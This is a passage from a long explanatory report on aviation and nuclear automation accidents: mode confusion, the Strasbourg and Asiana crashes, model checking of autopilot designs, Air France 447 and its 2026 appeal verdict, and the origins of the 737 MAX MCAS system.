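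A letter to the utilities might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, because its mechanism was known and the remedy was simple. Perrow's defenders can fairly answer that a large organisation always has many warnings, that the important one is obvious only afterwards, and that the next accident may well combine failures in different parts. But these points bear on whether accidents in general will continue, and they don't show that this one was unavoidable.

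### What changed after the accident

The NRC required plants to install a direct indicator of whether the relief valve was open, using either the valve's position or the flow in the pipe below it. For Westinghouse reactors, it also ordered a change to the logic that, at Beznau, had required a low water level before the injection pumps would start.

Every plant also had to review its control room and correct significant deficiencies. The quicker changes were due by September 1981 and the slower ones by April 1982, or before a new plant received its licence. Mallory and colleagues examined nine control rooms and then wrote the guide for these reviews. No human-engineering standards existed for nuclear control rooms, so they borrowed from military and aerospace practice. Reviewers were to compare each panel with the guidelines, judge whether any departure could affect safety, and choose a correction.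 Many corrections were cheap, such as new labels or lines painted around related controls.

Most control rooms designed before the accident fell short of these standards. This strengthened the case for reform, but it also means a poor control room was not enough by itself to cause a meltdown, or there would have been many more meltdowns.

Emergency procedures also changed. The older ones required operators to diagnose the problem and then follow the steps for it, which was little help if the diagnosis was wrong. The newer, symptom-based procedures start from measurements, such as how close the coolant is to boiling, and set out how to keep the core cool whatever the cause. With such a procedure, the crew at Three Mile Island could have restored injection without knowing that the relief valve was open.

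US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to share operating experience. The NRC's notices, including the one about the short circuit, served the same purpose. They addressed the failure to share lessons after Davis-Besse most directly, although a notice is useful only if the utility uses it in training.

Mallory and colleagues expected better panels to reduce errors, but based this on experience in other industries. No US commercial reactor has had a comparable meltdown since, in well over 4,000 reactor years of operation. At a rate of one accident every 400 reactor years, there would have been about ten. That rate is very uncertain, though, because it is based on a single accident. The reforms also came at the same time as changes to equipment and training, so we cannot tell from the record how much any one of them contributed.

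Davis-Besse later came close to repeating the start of the accident. On 9 June 1985 the plant was running at 90% power when it lost all its feedwater, and both steam generators boiled dry. NRC's *Issue 125* records that the relief valve opened and closed twice, then opened a third time and stayed open for an unknown period. The pressure fell rapidly, which made recovery harder, but the crew brought the plant under control. The crew had an easier problem than the one at Three Mile Island because the valve eventually closed.

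## Why do trained pilots lose track of what the autopilot is doing?

The crew at Three Mile Island was wrong about a valve, but airline pilots can be wrong about the automation itself: which mode is active, what target the aircraft is flying towards, or what will happen when it gets there. Experienced pilots make these mistakes in aircraft that are working normally. One such mistake probably led to an Airbus A320 crashing into a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992.

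### How a mode changes

An airliner's flight management system stores the planned route and follows it, using the autopilot to steer and the autothrottle to set engine power. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots used this system on the Boeing 737-300. Pilots can type a whole flight path into a computer, including altitudes and speeds to meet along the way. They can also dial a single target, such as a heading or altitude, into a panel and press a button for the mode that will reach it.

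The system offered at least five ways to change altitude. In vertical speed mode, for example, the aircraft climbs or descends at a chosen number of feet per minute. In level change mode, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold a chosen airspeed, and the rate of climb or descent varies.

An autopilot's mode can change because a pilot presses a button or because the aircraft reaches a target. As the aircraft nears the selected altitude, for example, the autopilot leaves its climb mode, levels the aircraft off and then holds the altitude. The mode can also change to protect the aircraft. If a pilot selects too steep a climb and the airspeed leaves its target range, the 737-300's autopilot switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode. This protection is valuable, but it can sharply change the rate of climb without anyone touching the controls.

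A pilot's own input can also have an unexpected result, because its effect depends on the mode. In 1990 an A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. It was in "open descent", a mode that idles the engines and ignores any altitude limits programmed for the approach. According to Sarter and Woods, a pilot could enter this mode by dialling in a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off, within 200 feet of its previous target. They infer that the pilot at Bangalore did this without realising how close the target was, so he had no reason to look for a mode change. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

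Pilots learn of mode changes mainly from the flight mode annunciator, which shows abbreviations such as VERT SPD on a cockpit display. These labels work reasonably well when a pilot has just pressed a button and is looking for the result, but when the mode changes without a command, the pilot has no such reason to look. The pilot also has to remember what the mode does, which targets it uses and when it will end.

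Sarter and Woods found that pilots frequently had trouble when they moved between levels of automation with the autopilot still on. Public debate often focuses instead on the moment when an autopilot switches off, as on Air France flight 447 in 2009.

### Surveys and simulator studies

In the late 1980s, Earl Wiener found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. When Sarter and Woods gave the same statement to 737-300 pilots at one airline, about two-thirds agreed, and 45% said they still did not understand some modes and features. Only 135 of the 887 pilots who received this questionnaire replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply. The survey therefore shows that the automation had surprised many pilots, but it did not measure how often this happened.

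Sarter and Woods also asked pilots to describe individual surprises. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the pilots had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft then flew past the point where its display showed the descent beginning, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the system descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. This triggered an air traffic control alert and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

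Modes were only part of the problem. Uncommanded mode changes accounted for 28 reports, and another 38 concerned how the computer calculated a descent. A further 54 concerned data the computer had rejected, largely because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software. Pilots of the A320, a more heavily automated aircraft, also reported surprises in a similar survey that Sarter and Woods published in 1997.

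The researchers also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 in a simulator. The pilots mastered routine operations quickly but still had gaps in their understanding during the last sessions. For example, a pilot could describe what the autothrottle did during a normal takeoff but struggle to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

To test this more directly, Sarter and Woods asked 20 airline pilots to fly a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in aircraft with computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic control. The researchers designed the flight to include problems from their earlier studies, and asked the pilots questions along the way.

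Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. They did much worse on unusual situations:

- **Aborting a takeoff at 40 knots.** Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot must disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left this step out when they described the procedure. Of the four who included it, one did not know why it was necessary.
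- **Leaving the automatic approach mode.** Air traffic control may ask for this at short notice to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none.
- **Losing the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway.** The indicator and guidance bars disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at it.

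The pilots were only asked about the aborted takeoff, so their answers showed what they knew and not what they would have done. Two of them said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case, which might have worked. The researchers did not time the responses to the lost glideslope, so "several minutes" is an observer's estimate. But the lost glideslope is the hardest result to explain as a failure to look, because a warning can attract attention when it appears, whereas a pilot who looks at the space left by a missing symbol must still recognise that something is wrong.

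Many pilots had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one remarked afterwards. A pilot can avoid a poorly understood mode for years by using a few familiar ones, so ordinary flying may never expose the gap. Surveys that ask pilots how well they understand the system may therefore underestimate the problem.

Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, found 234 surprises in reports that US airline crews sent to a confidential safety database in 2012. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Air traffic controllers noticed 63% of the course deviations before the pilots did. More than half of the surprises occurred during arrival and approach, when crews have many other tasks. Woods and Sarter regard this as a general weakness of such automation, which needs the most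 attention when pilots are busiest.

Trippe and Mauro could identify the origin of 213 surprises, 140 of which followed pilot errors in operating the automation. In about half of those cases, the pilots had been trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. Better training would address some of these errors, but so would fewer late changes to a flight's clearance.

An unexpected mode change was itself the surprise in only ten cases. Similarly, *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) cites a 1996 review by an FAA team that identified lack of mode awareness in 6% of reports. Both figures could be too low, because pilots cannot easily report something they never noticed. For example, a pilot may report a missed altitude without realizing that the autopilot's mode caused it. Still, the figures suggest that mode confusion does not explain every automation surprise.

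### Air Inter 148: one window for two kinds of descent

An A320 pilot could set a descent as a rate in feet per minute or as an angle in degrees. The same window on the control panel showed either value, depending on the mode. At the time, 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33" and 3.3 degrees as "-3.3". The panel labelled the active mode, but the pilot had to check the label to know what the number meant. Sarter and Woods point out that the two targets look almost the same in the window, although they sound quite different when spoken.

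Other crews had already confused the vertical speed and flight path angle modes. Gawron lists an A320 crew approaching Gatwick in 1988 who intended a three-degree descent but were in vertical speed mode, and almost landed three miles short of the runway. At San Diego in 1990, a pilot set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees. The crew caught the error only after the aircraft had descended well below its minimum altitude.

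On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148 was approaching Strasbourg when it descended at about 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times the correct rate, and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French commission of inquiry could not establish with certainty why the descent was so steep. It thought it fairly probable that the crew had confused two autopilot modes or selected the wrong value, and highly unlikely that the control panel was faulty.

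The commission also judged the crew's performance below average, with little communication and too few checks on what the automation was doing. A late change to the approach had left them with a lot to do at once. They did not notice the high rate of descent, the nose-down attitude or the increasing speed. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted them.

The shared window can explain how the wrong descent began, and the crew's lack of checking helps explain why it continued. The incidents at Gatwick and San Diego strengthen the case that the window contributed, because they show that other crews made the same error. The window displayed the active mode, but its design did not make a dangerous value look different from a normal one. Airbus later changed it to show vertical speed in four digits.

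### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that no longer held the speed

The 2013 accident at San Francisco began with "flight level change", Boeing's name on some aircraft for a mode much like level change. It takes the aircraft to the altitude selected on the panel. In a pilot report published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), a Boeing 757 captain described using this mode to descend from 10,000 to 6,100 feet on an approach. He complained that it did not protect against breaking the altitude restrictions later in the approach.

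On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, was approaching San Francisco in good weather. The airport's glideslope was out of service and the aircraft was too high. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777, with an instructor beside him. He selected the autopilot's "flight level change" mode, apparently to descend faster. But the crew had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around). The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the automation began a climb.

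The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into "hold", a mode that leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. In other modes it would have added power as the aircraft slowed, and the captain expected it to do so, although the annunciator showed HOLD. The speed fell to about 103 knots, well below the target of 137, and the tail struck a seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

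The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose findings Gawron reproduces, gave the crew's actions as the probable cause. The crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated the automatic speed control, did not monitor the airspeed adequately and were slow to go around. The NTSB also named contributing factors. Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training did not adequately describe the complexities of the autothrottle and autopilot, which made a mode error more likely. The pilots did not follow standard practice when communicating about these systems, the captain had too little training in visual approaches, and the instructor did not supervise him adequately. Fatigue probably also affected the crew.

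Mode confusion explains why the captain did not expect the speed to fall. It explains less well why nobody acted sooner, since the displays showed the airspeed and pilots can read it without understanding the autothrottle. The NTSB found an omission in the documentation, which does not imply that Boeing or Asiana concealed how the system worked.

### Is complacency the explanation?

Lapses like these may happen because pilots fit new information into their current understanding of the situation, which seems sensible until something no longer fits. In a 2017 field survey of airline pilots, Robert de Boer and Sidney Dekker reported that pilots' experiences of automation surprise matched this account, known as sensemaking. They questioned a common explanation, complacency, in which a pilot trusts the automation too much because it nearly always works, and so monitors it less than a norm requires.

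The survey relies on pilots' accounts of their own surprises, and complacent pilots may not recognise or admit their complacency. But there are other reasons to doubt that complacency explains most cases. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, pilots who knew they were being studied still gave wrong answers about the autothrottle. They could not have learned what it did below 64 knots by monitoring it more carefully. Dekker makes a similar point about another accident, for which pilots had no appropriate training or written guidance and little chance of learning from experience.

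Complacency is also difficult to establish after an accident. Calling a crew complacent implies that they looked at an instrument less often than they should have, so investigators need a standard for how often is enough. If the only evidence is that the crew missed the problem, calling them complacent doesn't explain why they missed it.

Insufficient monitoring can still be a cause. Investigators of the Strasbourg and San Francisco crashes both found that the crews had failed to check basic information about the aircraft's flight. The survey does not refute those findings, but it suggests that telling pilots to pay more attention is not enough when the display is ambiguous or their training is incomplete.

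### Finding a surprise before the aircraft flies

Engineers can look for some of these mismatches while they are still designing a system. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) demonstrates a method on a case that Everett Palmer recorded at NASA. In Palmer's study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and in five cases an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude.

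In the case Rushby chose, air traffic control had cleared an aircraft to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain selected 5,000 on the panel, which armed an altitude limit so that the autopilot would stop the climb there. As the aircraft neared the limit, the autopilot automatically entered a levelling-off mode and disarmed the limit, because the new mode would stop the climb instead. If the pilot then selected a different climb mode, neither the limit nor the levelling-off mode remained to stop the climb.

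The table follows the sequence. The pilot's column gives Rushby's plausible reconstruction of what the pilot believed, which is that the climb mode determines how the aircraft climbs and that an armed limit stays armed until the aircraft reaches it.

| Event | Machine's state | Pilot's model | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain selects 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed mode, limit armed | Climbing, will stop at 5,000 feet | Yes |
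| Passing 4,000 feet, he switches to a climb at constant airspeed | Airspeed mode, limit armed | Climbing at a different rate, will stop at 5,000 feet | Yes |
| Three seconds later, the autopilot begins to level off | Levelling-off mode, limit disarmed | Climbing, will stop at 5,000 feet | Yes, since the aircraft will still stop |
| A tenth of a second later, he selects about 4,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed mode, limit disarmed | Climbing faster, will stop at 5,000 feet | No, they part here: the machine will keep climbing |
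| The aircraft passes 5,000 feet | Vertical speed mode, limit disarmed | Should have stopped | No, and the captain now notices |

"Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. His diagnosis was wrong, because the limit had armed and then disarmed itself. The only sign that the aircraft had become vulnerable was that the word ALT disappeared from one window of the annunciator. It disappeared a tenth of a second before he changed the climb rate, so he could not have read it and reacted in time.

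To find such cases automatically, an engineer writes two small descriptions, one of the machine and one of the pilot's model. Each consists of a set of states and rules for moving between them. A program then tries every possible sequence of events and checks whether the two still agree, a technique called model checking. In this example, they agree as long as the following holds:

*The pilot expects the aircraft to level off if, and only if, the limit is armed or the levelling-off mode is active.*

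In 0.24 seconds, Rushby's program found a sequence that broke this condition, in which the pilot arms the limit, the aircraft approaches the altitude, and the pilot then selects vertical speed. This was essentially what had happened in the simulator.

The program was also useful for testing fixes. Nancy Leveson and Palmer had studied the same case by hand and proposed keeping the limit armed until the autopilot entered altitude hold. Rushby used the program to test this change and found that it introduced a new problem, because a pilot who pressed altitude hold partway through a climb would now disarm the limit without expecting to.

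He corrected that, and the program found another mismatch. A pilot who pressed the altitude button again to cancel the limit would expect the climb to continue, but an aircraft that had already begun to level off would keep levelling off. Rushby made the button inactive during levelling off, and the program then found no disagreement in any of the seven remaining states. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects, but their manual analysis had not reported the first one.

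Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether the limit is armed. He added a light that was on exactly when the limit was armed, and assumed that the pilot checked it before every action. With the repaired design, no pilot action then led to a surprise, because the light corrected any mistaken memory before the pilot acted.

### What makes a display adequate?

In the early 2000s, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed more general conditions for what a display must show. A display can combine several of a machine's internal states into one if the differences between them do not affect the user's task. In the third row of the table, for instance, the pilot does not need to know which part of the autopilot will stop the climb, as long as the climb will stop.

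For Degani and Heymann, a display and the user's knowledge of the machine are adequate together if three things can never happen:

- The display or the user's model indicates one mode while the machine is in another that matters to the task.
- The machine can change mode in response to an action or event in a way that the user's model leaves out.
- The user's model includes a mode change that the machine will not make.

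The MD-88 breaks the first condition when the pilot expects a limited climb and the autopilot is in an unlimited one. It also breaks the second, because the pilot's model omits that choosing a new climb mode can cancel the level-off. The conditions apply to manuals and training as well as screens, since manuals and training also shape what the user believes. Rushby notes that Degani and Heymann found an autopilot in service whose pilots could not always predict what their actions would do.

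The method depends on a model of the pilot, which an engineer has to guess or take from training material. Rushby argues that a plausible model is enough, because the aim is to find designs likely to cause errors, not to describe a particular pilot's mind. He did not know whether his description of the MD-88 autopilot matched the real one in every detail. A check that finds no problems therefore shows only that the pilot model and the autopilot description agree.

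A simple state model also misses problems of attention and perception. It counts a small label as information as soon as the label appears, even if the pilot is looking elsewhere or has only a tenth of a second to read it. The A320's control panel could pass a check based on such a model, because the panel labeled the active mode and the check doesn't measure how easily a tired person might mistake "-33" for "-3.3". Rushby acknowledges that his approach leaves out excessive demands on attention and difficulty recalling the right mental model.

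Simulator trials with real pilots can reveal these problems, but they cover only a small fraction of the possible situations. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) therefore combined model checking with a computer simulation of how pilots and automation behave over time. They intended the method for use early in design, when changes are still cheap.

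## What happens when an autopilot hands over without explaining why?

Pilots can be unprepared for an autopilot to stop even when it is in the mode they selected. In February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, was over the Pacific when its outer right engine slowly lost power. The autopilot kept the uneven thrust from swinging the nose to the right until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet. The crew recovered it, but it was badly damaged.

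Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, used this case to argue that the trouble with automated cockpits was too little feedback, not too much automation. He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands control either to an autopilot or to a first officer flying by hand. The two look much alike to the captain, who isn't flying in either case. But a first officer who had to keep correcting harder would probably mention it and wonder aloud why. The autopilot on flight 006 made the same corrections without any such warning, so the crew had little time to find the cause once the autopilot could no longer compensate.

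In another of Norman's cases, a three-engined airliner was leaking fuel from one wing, and the autopilot kept the aircraft level by slowly turning the control wheel in full view of the crew. The flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading that he could not explain. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin, and only then noticed that the wheel was turned to the right. When Norman took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer also failed to notice the wheel turning, even though he had read the original report.

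People do not always speak up either. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer called out that they were too low. The captain didn't answer, but he rarely did anyway. Norman included the crash to show that feedback can fail without any automation. It also weakens his thought experiment, which assumes a talkative colleague. He planned a formal test of the idea, but his paper includes no results.

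Norman thought it understandable that designers left out feedback, since the automation works without it. An engineer could easily program an autopilot to report an unusual amount of correction, but it was hard to build a system that would recognise problems nobody had anticipated and report them without becoming a nuisance. He concluded that automation should become either less capable or more capable, and later put the choice more starkly as full automation or none.

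### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its autopilot had disconnected because the aircraft lost reliable measurements of its speed, whereas the autopilot on flight 006 had been compensating for a growing fault. The most detailed account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation investigators.

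An airliner calculates its speed from the pressure of the oncoming air, measured by forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes. Ice crystals probably entered the A330's three heated probes faster than the heaters could clear them, so the measured speeds fell and no longer agreed. The autopilot needed at least two valid sets of air data.

The bad speed readings also changed how the aircraft responded to the pilots. In "normal law", the usual flight-control rules, the computers prevent a stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. When the speeds became unreliable, the computers switched to "alternate law", which has a stall warning but does not prevent a stall. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep, and it loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot must lower the nose.

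The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier. One copilot was flying from the right seat while the other monitored from the left. Times in the table are in UTC.

| Time | Aircraft and displays | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects, alternate law begins, aircraft rolls right | The pilot flying takes control, corrects the roll and raises the nose |
| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | Stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time | He continues flying by hand |
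| 2:10:16 | The nose is rising towards 11 degrees | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| From about 2:10:25 | Aircraft climbs to about 37,000 feet | The monitoring pilot asks him several times to descend, and he partly lowers the nose |
| 2:10:36 | Speed on the left display becomes valid again, at 223 knots | |
| 2:10:51 | Stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds | The pilot flying selects full thrust and raises the nose |
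| About 2:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots | He keeps raising the nose |
| 2:11:37 | Aircraft is stalled and falling | The monitoring pilot takes control, and the other takes it back without saying so |
| About 2:11:45 | Speeds become invalid and the warning stops | The captain has just returned |
| About 2:12:17 | Speeds become valid and the warning returns | The pilot flying has pushed the nose down |
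| 2:14:28 | Recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea | |

BEA simulated the first 54 seconds after 2:10:00 and found that, without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft would have slowly rolled left but changed little in pitch or altitude. The autopilot's disconnection therefore did not itself cause the climb, and the crew had time to work out what was wrong, provided they held the aircraft roughly steady.

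### What reached the crew

For up to a minute, some or all of the aircraft's speed measurements were wrong. The speed shown on the left display was invalid for 29 seconds, and the standby instrument took about half a minute longer to recover. The flight recorder did not store the speed shown on the right display, in front of the pilot flying, so the investigators could reconstruct only part of what he saw.

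The computers had other information that they did not display. Sensors measured the angle of attack, which the stall warning depended on, but the pilots had no gauge for it. A marker on the speed scale normally shows the speed at which the warning starts, but it disappears when the flight-control computers reject the speed data. The computers had also detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but they did not display this. The messages for the disconnections listed the functions that had stopped, and under Airbus's procedure the crew had to recognise for themselves that the speeds were unreliable.

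The monitoring pilot recognised this 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. He also said that the aircraft had lost its usual protections. The crew therefore had the basic explanation for the handover early on, but neither pilot connected it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to switch off the remaining automatic guidance and set a known combination of pitch and thrust. That combination keeps an aircraft flying safely without a speed reading.

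They also had clear evidence that something was going wrong. The displays showed the nose pointing up and the altitude increasing, and the monitoring pilot said they were climbing. The stall warning then sounded for almost a minute, including about 40 seconds after all the displayed speeds were valid again.

The flight director, a pair of crossed bars on each pilot's main display, shows which way to steer. The bars disappeared when the speed data failed but came back by themselves whenever two sets of data agreed for about a second. From 2:10:26 to 2:10:36, they indicated a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. From 2:10:47 to 2:11:40, while the stall warning was sounding most of the time, they indicated a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. A pilot who steered accurately to keep the bars centred could therefore have been making the stall worse.

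Two other displays may have encouraged the pilot to raise the nose. The blocked probes made two of the three measuring systems show an altitude about 300 feet too low, which might explain a small initial correction but not a climb of 3,000 feet. Around the start of the long stall warning, an arrow predicting the aircraft's speed probably showed it accelerating, because the measured speed had suddenly jumped back to its correct value. A pilot who feared going too fast would have had a reason to keep the nose up.

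The stall warning became misleading once the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and silenced the warning. This rule was meant to prevent false alarms when too little air flowed over the sensors. When the pilot pushed the nose down, which was the correct response, the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the warning started again. He could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall. But the pattern was inconsistent, because the investigators linked two of the warning's ten returns after 2:11:45 to him raising the nose.

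### Design, training or crew coordination?

These design faults did not start the climb. The pilot began raising the nose before the flight director bars first disappeared and came back, and the stall warning stopped only after it had sounded for 54 seconds and the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees. The bars may have helped keep the aircraft climbing, and the warning's silence may have made recovery harder.

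The investigators also studied 13 earlier incidents in which A330s and similar A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. In all of them, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight director bars disappeared and came back. Every aircraft stayed within the speeds and angles at which it could fly safely, and apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Most crews therefore coped with much the same displays.

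However, BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Four had not identified the problem. In two cases, pilots re-engaged the autopilot when two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. The other crews generally survived by making small corrections or descending while the probes cleared, so their success is not good evidence that the procedure or the training worked. The comparison also leaves out incidents with too little data, and an earlier one, on an A330 in 2003, was closer to the accident. Both pilots pulled the nose up after the autopilot disconnected, and the stall warning sounded several times. They then pushed the nose down sharply and recovered.

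All three pilots of flight 447 had practised an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator in the previous year or so. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that lawyers for the families argued the pilots were not trained for such an emergency at high altitude. Altitude matters because, at cruise, the angle of attack was normally only about 1.5 degrees below the level that would trigger the stall warning, so turbulence alone could set it off briefly. Crews in comparable incidents noticed the warning, but many thought it was inconsistent with what else they saw.

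Air France had also split Airbus's procedure into an emergency manoeuvre that pilots had to memorise and a checklist for a stable aircraft. A crew that went straight to the checklist because the flight seemed safe would find no reminder there to switch off the flight directors.

Poor coordination between the pilots made matters worse. The monitoring pilot read out the warning messages in no clear order, noticed the climb late and did not make sure that his colleague corrected it. Both later moved their controls at the same time. An older United Airlines study, which Norman cites, suggests that such hesitation is not unusual. Captains in a simulator pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach, and their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground.

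The investigators' summary of the causes starts with the disagreement between the measured speeds, followed by the pilot's control inputs, the crew's failure to use the procedure, the late and insufficient correction, and the failure to recognise the approaching stall and then the stall itself. Their recommendations cover training, cockpit design and regulation. The findings best support the explanation that the crew's actions caused the stall, while weak training and ambiguous displays made those actions more likely and harder to correct.

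### Startle and loss of practice

A loud noise or sudden jolt can trigger a startle reflex that briefly disrupts what a person is doing. Surprise can last much longer, because the person has to form a new understanding of the situation. The crew of flight 447 had reason to be both startled and surprised. They had expected turbulence, but not the loss of the autopilot and their speed readings within seconds.

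For the 2013 paper *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well and consistently to emergencies such as a stall when these came up as they did in training. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, the pilots' responses were less appropriate and varied much more. The experiment tested surprise more than the startle reflex, but it shows how a pilot can pass a stall exercise and still handle a real stall badly.

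Surprise may also affect which information people take in. BEA cites laboratory studies in which people tended to favour what they saw over what they heard when the two conflicted. It also cites research suggesting that pilots under a heavy workload may disregard an alarm altogether. On flight 447 the stall warning was a sound, while the flight director bars were directly in front of the pilot. The recorders could not show where he was looking, so this remains a possible explanation.

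The evidence for lost skill is more mixed. Norman suggested that reliance on automation may have degraded manual flying, as Bainbridge had argued about industrial plants, but he gave no measurements. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a 747 simulator with different amounts of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map or recognising that an instrument had failed.

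Long-haul pilots get little practice at flying by hand. The pilot flying had flown 61 hours in the 30 days before the accident but made only two take-offs and one landing. His large control movements are consistent with poor hand-flying skills at high altitude, though he may never have had much chance to develop them. The crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with a procedure they had practised fits the 2014 results better.

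### What changed after the crash

In August 2009, the European Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to remove flight 447's type of probe from A330s and A340s. Associated Press' *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict* reports that an AP investigation at the time found Airbus had known of problems with these probes since at least 2002, and that the crash led to changes in the rules for airspeed sensors and in pilot training. MercoPress' *Air France and Airbus found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2026) also mentions new sensors and stronger training.

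US rules issued in 2013 gave airlines until 2019 to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings and to recover from a full stall. Earlier training often stopped at the approach to a stall. Congress had called for better stall training after another crash, near Buffalo in February 2009, so flight 447 was not the only reason for the change.

BEA made 41 recommendations. It asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, which would have directly shown the crew the quantity that mattered most. Better probes make this failure less likely, while the training and display changes would also help after failures with other causes.

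### The criminal case

A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter in 2023. It found both companies negligent but saw no certain causal link between their negligence and the crash. The Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 21 May 2026 and fined each company €225,000, the maximum.

The appeal judges held that the first court had considered the pilots' actions without the events that led to them. Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) reports that the judges faulted Airbus for underestimating the seriousness of the probe failures and for not informing the airlines that used the probes. Air France was accused of not training its pilots for probe icing despite knowing the risk. These are omissions, and a conviction for involuntary manslaughter does not require proof that either company deliberately concealed the danger.

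The court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This goes further than the investigators' report, which lists the crew's control inputs among the causes and is not meant to assign blame. The two findings are compatible if the pilots' errors were a foreseeable result of poor information and training, which is roughly how the court reasoned. But the errors were not inevitable, because the pilots in the 13 earlier incidents faced similar displays without losing control.

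Airbus and Air France deny criminal liability and have appealed to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, according to Boursorama's *France-Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris*. The appeals still appeared to be pending in early October 2026.

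## What were the pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX not told?

Boeing left an automatic system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down, out of the 737 MAX pilots' manuals. Unlike the automation on Air France flight 447, which stopped and left the pilots to fly by hand, MCAS activated while the pilots were already flying by hand. A false sensor reading triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

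### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft in response, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737. The main account of what followed is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

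The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new engines further forward and higher up. This made the nose more likely to pitch up at a high angle of attack, which could bring the aircraft closer to a stall. It also meant that, during a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires in certification tests, pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled back, although the rules require a smooth response. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

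MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the angle of attack was too high. It did this only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. Pilots adjust the stabiliser's angle, or "trim" the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. The column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is too far out of position, pulling on the column may not be enough to raise the nose.

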